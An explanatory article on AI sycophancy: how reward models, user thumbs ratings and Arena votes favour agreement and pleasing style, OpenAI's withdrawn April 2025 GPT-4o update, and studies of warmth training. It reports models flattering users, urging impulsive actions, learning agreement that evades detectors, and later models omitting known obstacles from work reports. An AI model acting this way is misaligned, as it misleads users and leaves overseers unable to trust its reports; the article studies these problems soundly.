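### What public reward models favour

To find out how often the reward gap favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which Sharma and colleagues had added pressure from the user. The user either suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer by saying that it doesn't seem right. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

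Agreement with the user had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Human feedback can make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and for most of these questions it should have made the assistant more willing to correct people.

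The 30 to 40% figure is also rough. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions, and the researchers didn't control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. A reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly could therefore seem to favour agreement. Not all the prompts contain a clear factual mistake. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

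Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the gaps predict behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This applies optimisation pressure without further training, and a larger N applies more. An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's possible answers becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely to reach the user. With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one at the median becomes half as likely.

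The answers came from a different model from the ones used to measure the gaps. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the central claim, since the same procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions, as expected from the gaps.

The evidence on full training is weaker. Shapira and colleagues found that one public model agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before. The reward gaps alone don't obviously predict this increase. If 35% of prompts had a gap of 0.405 towards agreement and the other 65% had an equal gap towards correction, a pressure of 5 would lower overall agreement from 50% to about 38%. The increase could come from larger gaps on some prompts, different starting rates, or differences between the reward signal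 used in training and the reward models in the experiment.

Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results with the reward model for Claude 2. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat the poem mistakes and to praise an argument more when the user liked it. The same reward model can evidently increase or reduce agreement with the user, depending on the prompts, the starting model and the optimisation method.

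Some sycophancy was already present when that reinforcement learning began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. When they placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, even the base models shifted towards B, and they shifted more when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

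By contrast, when the user objected to an answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answer, while every fine-tuned version dropped its answer more often than its base model did. Fine-tuning includes imitation of written answers as well as preference training, so this result doesn't show that ratings alone are responsible. Better ratings would address only part of the problem, since some deference to users comes from ordinary text.

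### Whether people should rate replies to their own messages

Raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when the rater wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent raters.

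The conjecture is plausible, and it matters for chat products, where users usually rate answers to their own questions. But nobody has tested it directly. The hh-rlhf raters wrote their own messages and favoured agreement, which fits the conjecture, but the analysis did not compare them with independent raters. They were also crowdworkers paid to chat with a model, so they may not have believed everything they typed.

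The differences among the three datasets in the table don't settle the matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters may think more about values. The datasets also differ in users, questions and models. A proper test would have both the author of each message and an independent rater judge the same pair of answers, then train a reward model on each set of votes.

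Even if the conjecture is right, independent raters wouldn't fully solve the problem. They can share the user's misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes fell for persuasive falsehoods in other people's conversations. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better, but a rater who shares the user's mistake wouldn't notice it in the answer.

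Replacing human raters with AI graders can reintroduce the same bias through the grading criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. They then trained a small Llama model with an AI grader, using one set of criteria that emphasised each value and another that favoured its opposite.

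For all 20 values, emphasising the value produced more unjustified agreement than favouring its opposite, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000, which is consistent with optimisation amplifying a small bias. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and a random selection of values gave effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can reward agreement, but not how often they do.

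### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the votes alone and correcting the reward. When a user's claim is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with it. The penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the example of the repealed ban, m₁ / m₀ is 1.5 at a pressure of 1 and 1.5⁵ at a pressure of 5, so the penalty is 0.405 in both cases. It cancels the reward gap exactly, and agreement stays at 50%.

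Of all the ways to keep agreement from rising on a prompt, this penalty keeps the model closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to that prompt, so training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones. But it only prevents agreement from increasing, so an assistant that confirms a false claim half the time before training will still do so half the time afterwards.

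Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false claims, because calculating a separate one for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The single penalty keeps agreement from rising on average but allows it to rise on some questions. They didn't test either version in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

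To apply the penalty, a developer has to know whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees with them. If the developer wrongly judges the user to be mistaken, the penalty could fall on an assistant for agreeing with someone who is right. Agreement is also difficult to identify because it is often implicit. For example, an answer that discusses why Congress might have wanted to repeal the ban, without saying when or how it ended, leaves the user's mistake uncorrected without stating it.

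Small gaps in detection can have large effects when the pressure is high. Suppose the detector misses one in ten of the agreeing answers in the example, and those answers keep their full reward. At a pressure of 1, agreement rises only from 50% to 51%. At a pressure of 5, it rises to 62%, and undetected agreeing answers grow from 5% of all answers to 29%. Training would in effect have taught the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

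Current detectors of sycophancy are only moderately reliable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had GPT-4o judge whether answers to people describing personal conflicts suggested that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, but the annotators agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, which also considers whether the user's claim is valid, matched human labels in about 92% of cases.

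Both figures come from answers that had not been optimized to evade the grader. Detection is harder when the detector is used as a penalty, because training then rewards whatever agreement it misses. Developers would need to keep checking the detector against human judgements as the assistant's answers change, and the people judging would need to know the facts.

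## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the rollback. It followed on 2 May with *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and testing. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from these two documents, and therefore from OpenAI's own analysis of its mistake.

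### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI wanted the update to make ChatGPT's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". It expected users to find the change subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

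The first account describes the faulty model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, more worrying account describes how the model, besides flattering people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Undeserved praise for a poem does little damage, but someone furious with an employer could lose their job if the model encourages them to resign that night. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. By its own count, 500 million people were using it each week.

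### What changed in training

OpenAI updates its models by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT, but it now combines rewards from several sources. The rewards favor answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the *Model Spec*, and that users like. How OpenAI weights the rewards affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had developed separately, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

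A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives less information than a comparison between two answers. The user rates one answer without seeing an alternative, usually soon after reading it and before finding out whether the advice was good. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user who believes something false may well give one when ChatGPT agrees.

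OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. The company didn't explain what the primary signal measures or publish any weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, user feedback scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two.

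| Weight on user feedback | Gap in total reward | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 in favour of correcting | 12% |
| 40% | 0.2 in favour of agreeing | 73% |

The last column assumes a model that starts out agreeing half the time and the same optimisation pressure of 5 as in the earlier examples. Only the weights change. Both signals score the answers as before, so a developer who tested each signal separately would not see the problem.

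OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The two accounts also leave it unclear whether using thumbs data was new. The first describes thumbs as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models to apply its principles, while the second describes an additional reward signal introduced with this update. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI had used thumbs before, but not directly as a reward.

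### Why OpenAI's review missed the problem

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. The safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too nice to ordinary users. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the *Model Spec* already discouraged it.

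The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The results suggested that people liked the update.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and decided to launch. It later called the decision "the wrong call", and Willison considered it the biggest miss of the episode.

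The A/B tests deserved less weight than they got because they weren't independent of the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, then judged it partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people would do well on these tests whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because they judged the model against OpenAI's principles as well as their own reactions.

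In its second account, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Personality, reliability, hallucination and deception can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
- Spot checks count for more in the final decision, and volunteers may get to try some models in an "alpha" phase first.
- OpenAI will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and will check more thoroughly whether models follow the *Model Spec*.
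- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI had already promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the cause most directly, but it's also the hardest to carry out. Users can rate a response within seconds but may need months to learn that a business plan was bad, and OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure satisfaction over such a period.

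### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a more lasting remedy in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests. Changing the system prompt is easy but has a limited effect, so this time the company trained the model to be less sycophantic. It took conversations representative of real ones, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward.

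On a fixed set of messages that could draw out sycophantic answers, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so these results show an improvement over the ordinary GPT-4o of that summer.

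These are large reductions, but OpenAI had also trained on what it was measuring. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that a model trained this way learns to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous in the long run. It concedes that GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that even making it subtler was a large improvement. Testing on real traffic makes it less likely that GPT-5 had merely learned to handle a few test prompts, but it can't reveal sycophancy that the scoring method misses. OpenAI found 75% agreement between its factuality grader and human judgements, but reported no such comparison for its sycophancy scores.

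GPT-5 also drew a backlash from users who found it "stiff and robotic" and GPT-4o more personable, according to the data-labelling company Surge AI. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Later that August, OpenAI made GPT-5's default tone warmer and said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. GPT-5.1, released in November, was warmer still.

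The complaints show why a developer can't simply train for the lowest possible sycophancy score, since a model that achieves it by being curt will lose some of its users. They don't prove that people wanted to be flattered, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and someone can miss a friendly manner without wanting an assistant that agrees with everything.

OpenAI also began to test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reported that this work had reduced the number of responses falling short of its standards by 65 to 80%. By the time it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made tests of emotional reliance a standard part of its pre-launch safety review.

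OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it through the company's API. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people. Some were attached enough to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

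### What OpenAI's 2026 system cards report

OpenAI reported no sycophancy score in the safety sections of three system cards for ChatGPT's everyday models: *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026). The safety and alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) don't include a section on sycophancy either. OpenAI may well still run sycophancy tests before launches, as it promised, but without published scores, outsiders can't check whether the gains it reported for GPT-5 lasted through the later changes in tone.

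The cards do cover emotional reliance. To test for it, OpenAI simulates long conversations with difficult users and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became the default for paying users in August, scored 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI treated the two as comparable. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. This test overlaps with a sycophancy test but can't replace one, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

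GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the self-harm version of the test fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI launched the model anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. As in April 2025, there was a worrying result before launch and a reassuring one from real users. But this time OpenAI had looked for bad answers in the online test instead of relying on whether people liked the model, so the reassuring result was stronger evidence than it had been in April 2025.

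The cards also show that OpenAI has continued to adjust its models' tone. It trained GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". The model still did better than its predecessor at hedging when there was real uncertainty on a benchmark of health conversations, so removing needless caveats doesn't have to make an assistant overconfident. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats.

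The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out in November. It opens with seven main safety findings, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. None of them is about sycophancy. The closest is that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such a report may please the user more than it should, but it does so by concealing obstacles rather than by agreeing with the user's opinions.

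### User feedback as a training signal

The April update doesn't prove that training on users' ratings produces sycophancy, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI changed several things at once and never published a test that separated their effects. It could have retrained the model with every change except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then with those ratings as the only change, and measured sycophancy in both. OpenAI found that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but its launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, so any of the changes could still have made the model more sycophantic.

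The theory and the preference data in the previous section make the thumbs signal a plausible cause of the flattery. The case also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages, though only a comparison with independent raters could confirm it. Even if the thumbs signal was responsible, the same data might do no harm if it were given less weight or combined with a reward that penalises flattery.

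The case is much stronger evidence about testing than about which change caused the sycophancy. Users in the A/B tests liked a model that OpenAI withdrew days after release because it failed the company's own standards. Whichever change was to blame, user approval was not a reliable guide to whether the answers were honest.

OpenAI still uses user feedback in training. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which model handles each request. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include which responses users prefer, when users switch models, and measured correctness.

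The company also uses complaints in a safer way. Its 2026 system cards include a factuality test built from conversations in which users flagged an error. In the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards, an AI grader with web access checks the new model's answers to the same prompts, so users help find difficult cases but don't decide what is true. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this test than GPT-5.5 Instant. But the test covers only conversations in which users noticed an error, and a user who is pleased to have a false belief confirmed is unlikely to flag the answer.

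## Votes and training that favour a pleasing style

OpenAI never published the ratings behind its April update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the approval was for flattery and how much was for a friendlier tone or better answers. Such questions are easier to study with data from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), the public voting site that supplied one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS, which ran the site with the University of California, Berkeley, released votes together with measurements of each answer's style.

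### How Arena separates style from content

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, but it gives one score to each model where a reward model gives one to each answer. In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't match many people's experience of the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control, which adds four measures of style to the formula:

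P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two models' scores, and each z compares their answers on one feature: length, lists, headings or bold text. Each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. To calculate each z, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then puts the four features on a common scale so that their weights can be compared.

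The regression can estimate the weights because the same models are compared many times, and the difference in length between their answers varies from one request to the next. Suppose model A beats model B in 62% of votes with answers that are one unit longer. That win rate corresponds to a total gap of 0.49. If length contributes 0.25, the models' own scores differ by only 0.24, and A would win 56% of votes if the answers were equally long.

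| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes by far the most. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of votes, and an answer one unit higher on lists would win 51%. Even the 56% preference for length could have a large effect in training. If a reward model learned it, and the starting model wrote the longer kind of answer half the time, a pressure of 5 would raise that share to 78%. Formatting appears to matter more when LMSYS leaves length out of the analysis, probably because long answers also contain more lists and headings, so some of the effect of length is attributed to formatting.

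Controlling for all four features changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Rank on all requests | Rank on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest, so their style had probably been making up for weaker content. But style can't explain the whole ranking, since the top model stayed first.

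Style control may also correct too much. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that length can correlate with quality, as when a model shows its reasoning on a difficult problem. A voter may prefer that answer for its reasoning rather than its length, but the regression attributes the preference to length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials that would change an answer's length or formatting but not its content.

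The weights also depend on what people use a model for. In August 2025 the site found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to a search ranking that didn't correct for style, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The style-controlled ranking was the default for ordinary text by October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for style.

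### Meta's Llama 4 entry

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April. Scores in that part of the ranking are close together, so the 30-place difference exaggerates the gap in scores.

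In the more than 2,000 contests that the site published, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often included emoticons. LMArena tightened its rules and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality people saw on early problems in running the models.

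*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the launch. Entering the best of 27 variants is best-of-N selection with whole models in place of answers and the public in place of a reward model. Part of the winner's lead will come from luck and part from suiting these voters' tastes. The paper also estimates that even limited extra data from Arena can improve a model's results by up to 112% on a test drawn from the same kind of requests. It concludes that developers are fitting their models to the site at the expense of general quality.

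Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had been its only advantages over the released model, it should have fallen much further. Either it was better in substance, or it pleased voters in ways the four features don't measure. Meta's two models differed in unknown ways, so their ranks alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Tone, errors and expressed doubt

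The four features leave out whether an answer sounds friendly. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). They had a Gemini model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and told it to judge the chatbot's manner and ignore how cheerful or grim the subject was.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers beat them 59% of the time. Negative answers beat neutral ones only 36% of the time, but very negative answers did so 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The sorting instructions described a neutral tone as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective, minimal emotion". Voters therefore tended to prefer warmer answers to the most objective-sounding ones, though they were choosing the better answer rather than judging objectivity.

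These win rates may overstate the effect of tone, because the more cheerful models may also be better. In the regression, which controls for the model and formatting, the weights for tone range from −0.043 for negative to +0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight for emoji is almost zero, so emoji probably weren't the reason people voted for Llama 4. Adding tone and emoji to the controls lowered the experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. Positive tone, like length, may be correlated with qualities that nobody measured.

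Voters do not seem to penalise errors consistently, so their preference for a pleasing style can affect accuracy. In July 2026, Arena compared its votes with factual accuracy. Search agents estimated the probability that each of over 2 million checkable claims was true, and the answer with the higher average won a "factuality battle". About 87% of the claims in ordinary chat were true. Across models, factual accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight.

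When accuracy is averaged over claims, an answer with one safe claim scores 100% and beats an answer with nine true claims and one false one, though many readers would learn more from the second. Votes may therefore differ from accuracy scores partly because voters reasonably prefer fuller answers. Comparing whole models also can't show how voters treat an error in a particular answer.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji wrote deliberately flawed answers with the help of a language model and asked crowdworkers, experts and other models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A wrong date is harder to notice than a grammatical mistake because the reader has to know or look up the correct date.

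Raters who can't check a claim might judge it by how confident it sounds, and so mark down answers that admit doubt. The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's data, an authoritative manner was one of the features that made raters more likely to prefer an answer. But InstructGPT's contractors, following their instructions, seem to have favoured hedged answers. Arena reports that refusals to give an informative answer do badly with voters, but this doesn't show how voters treat a useful answer that includes a justified "I'm not sure".

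A clean test would show raters the same answer with and without a statement of doubt, on questions where doubt is sometimes justified. Even then, a single vote is a poor way to reward honest uncertainty. About seven in ten of the answers an assistant calls 70% certain should be right, but a voter who sees only one can't tell whether they are.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warm and counted their mistakes. Their experiment tests what happens to a model that learns to be friendlier, which Arena's data can't show. The work first appeared in July 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

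The researchers took 3,667 answers from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o to imitate the warm versions. The fine-tuned models sounded warmer according to both an automatic measure and human raters.

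The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and every question had a clear right answer. On plain questions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9). In a short summary of the work, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

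The gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a false belief to the question:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference to the gap. The effect of sadness is worrying because people in distress are among those most likely to look for a warm assistant, and they may struggle to check what it tells them. The paper's abstract reports an overall rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, which fits the worse conditions better than it fits plain questions.

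Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because it shows that the training procedure alone didn't cause the errors. The warm answers were also shorter than the originals, but length didn't explain the errors either, since allowing for it only reduced the effect to 7.0 points.

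The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have concluded that the new personality was harmless. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked reassuring before the April update.

One objection is that the researchers' definition of a warm style included "validating language", along with empathy, informality and words such as "we". If the training answers validated users more often, the training taught some of the extra agreement with false beliefs directly, rather than as a side effect of friendliness. Validation can't easily explain the errors on plain questions, where the user expressed no belief.

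The training used no human preferences, so the experiment shows what happens when a developer trains a model to be warm, but it doesn't show that human ratings would push a model toward warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues mention raters who reward warmth over correctness as one possible source of the link between warmth and error. Another is ordinary human conversation, in which people soften hard truths to spare feelings, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to soften the truth.

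Arena's votes supply part of the missing evidence, since voters lean modestly towards a positive tone. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models only to imitate the warm answers, whereas real preference training also rewards accuracy, at least where raters can recognise it. Training on votes might therefore do less harm than they measured, though it could do more if developers optimise heavily for votes. Their five models also all date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

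### Whether training for one value brings others

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, came closer to real preference training. They took four existing preference datasets, including hh-rlhf, and had a language model list the values that each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, such as honesty, empathy, humour and fairness, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed that value and marked that answer as the winner, even where the original label favoured the other. They then used direct preference optimisation to train eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on one value at a time.

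The models then wrote about 212 political issues, from cryptocurrency rules to fascism. Training for one value usually brought related ones with it, such as innovation with creativity, fairness with justice, and respect and transparency with honesty. When the researchers increased optimisation pressure by reducing β from 0.9 to 0.01, the share of honesty-trained models' answers that expressed honesty rose from 16% to 59%.

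In a separate test of humanlike behaviour, models trained for any of the 15 values showed more empathy and validated users more than the original models did. This effect is harder to explain for training on legality or privacy than for training on empathy. If the result is right, a developer could make an assistant more soothing while trying to improve something else.

The experiment doesn't firmly establish that the values themselves caused the changes. Arora and colleagues compared each model with its untrained original, so a change common to all 15 values could come from any further training on these datasets, which are full of empathetic answers. Models trained on randomly chosen pairs would have served as a control, as the cold models did for Ibrahim and colleagues.

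Most of the results also come from models that were both trained and given a system prompt to express the value. In models that were already finished assistants, the prompt had much more effect than the training. The finished Llama model expressed the target value in 2.8% of answers at first, 4.3% after training alone, 16.2% with the prompt alone and 21.5% with both. The side effects of prompting matter too, but they are weaker evidence of how preference data change a model.

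Arora and colleagues call the trained models "more validating and sycophantic". Their test measured validation, such as telling users that their feelings make sense, but not whether the models accepted false claims. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, and finished assistants trained for honesty did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worse on questions from the same test, but they had been trained for warmth and had to answer in free text. A model can evidently become more validating without becoming less truthful.

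### The value of a pleasant tone

Developers have good reasons to want their assistants to be pleasant. Someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis may take in a correction more easily if it is kind, and clear formatting can make a long explanation easier to follow. Arena similarly defends votes for style because an assistant has to communicate well to be useful. But it worries that a stylish answer will hide errors, so it now measures errors directly and lets users of the ranking choose to count accuracy as well as votes.

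Votes are good evidence that people like a positive tone when they first read an answer, but much weaker evidence that the tone helps them. Testing that would require studying what users understood, decided or felt later.

A single answer can be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on this when they asked GPT-4o to rewrite thousands of answers in a warmer style without changing the facts. Models trained on those answers were less accurate on new questions. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than fine-tuning did, so the loss depends partly on how a developer makes the model warm. OpenAI's report that it made GPT-5 warmer without increasing sycophancy is consistent with this, though it rests on the company's internal tests.

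Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work. Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement could be a third approach, since it would not reduce the reward for a warm correction.

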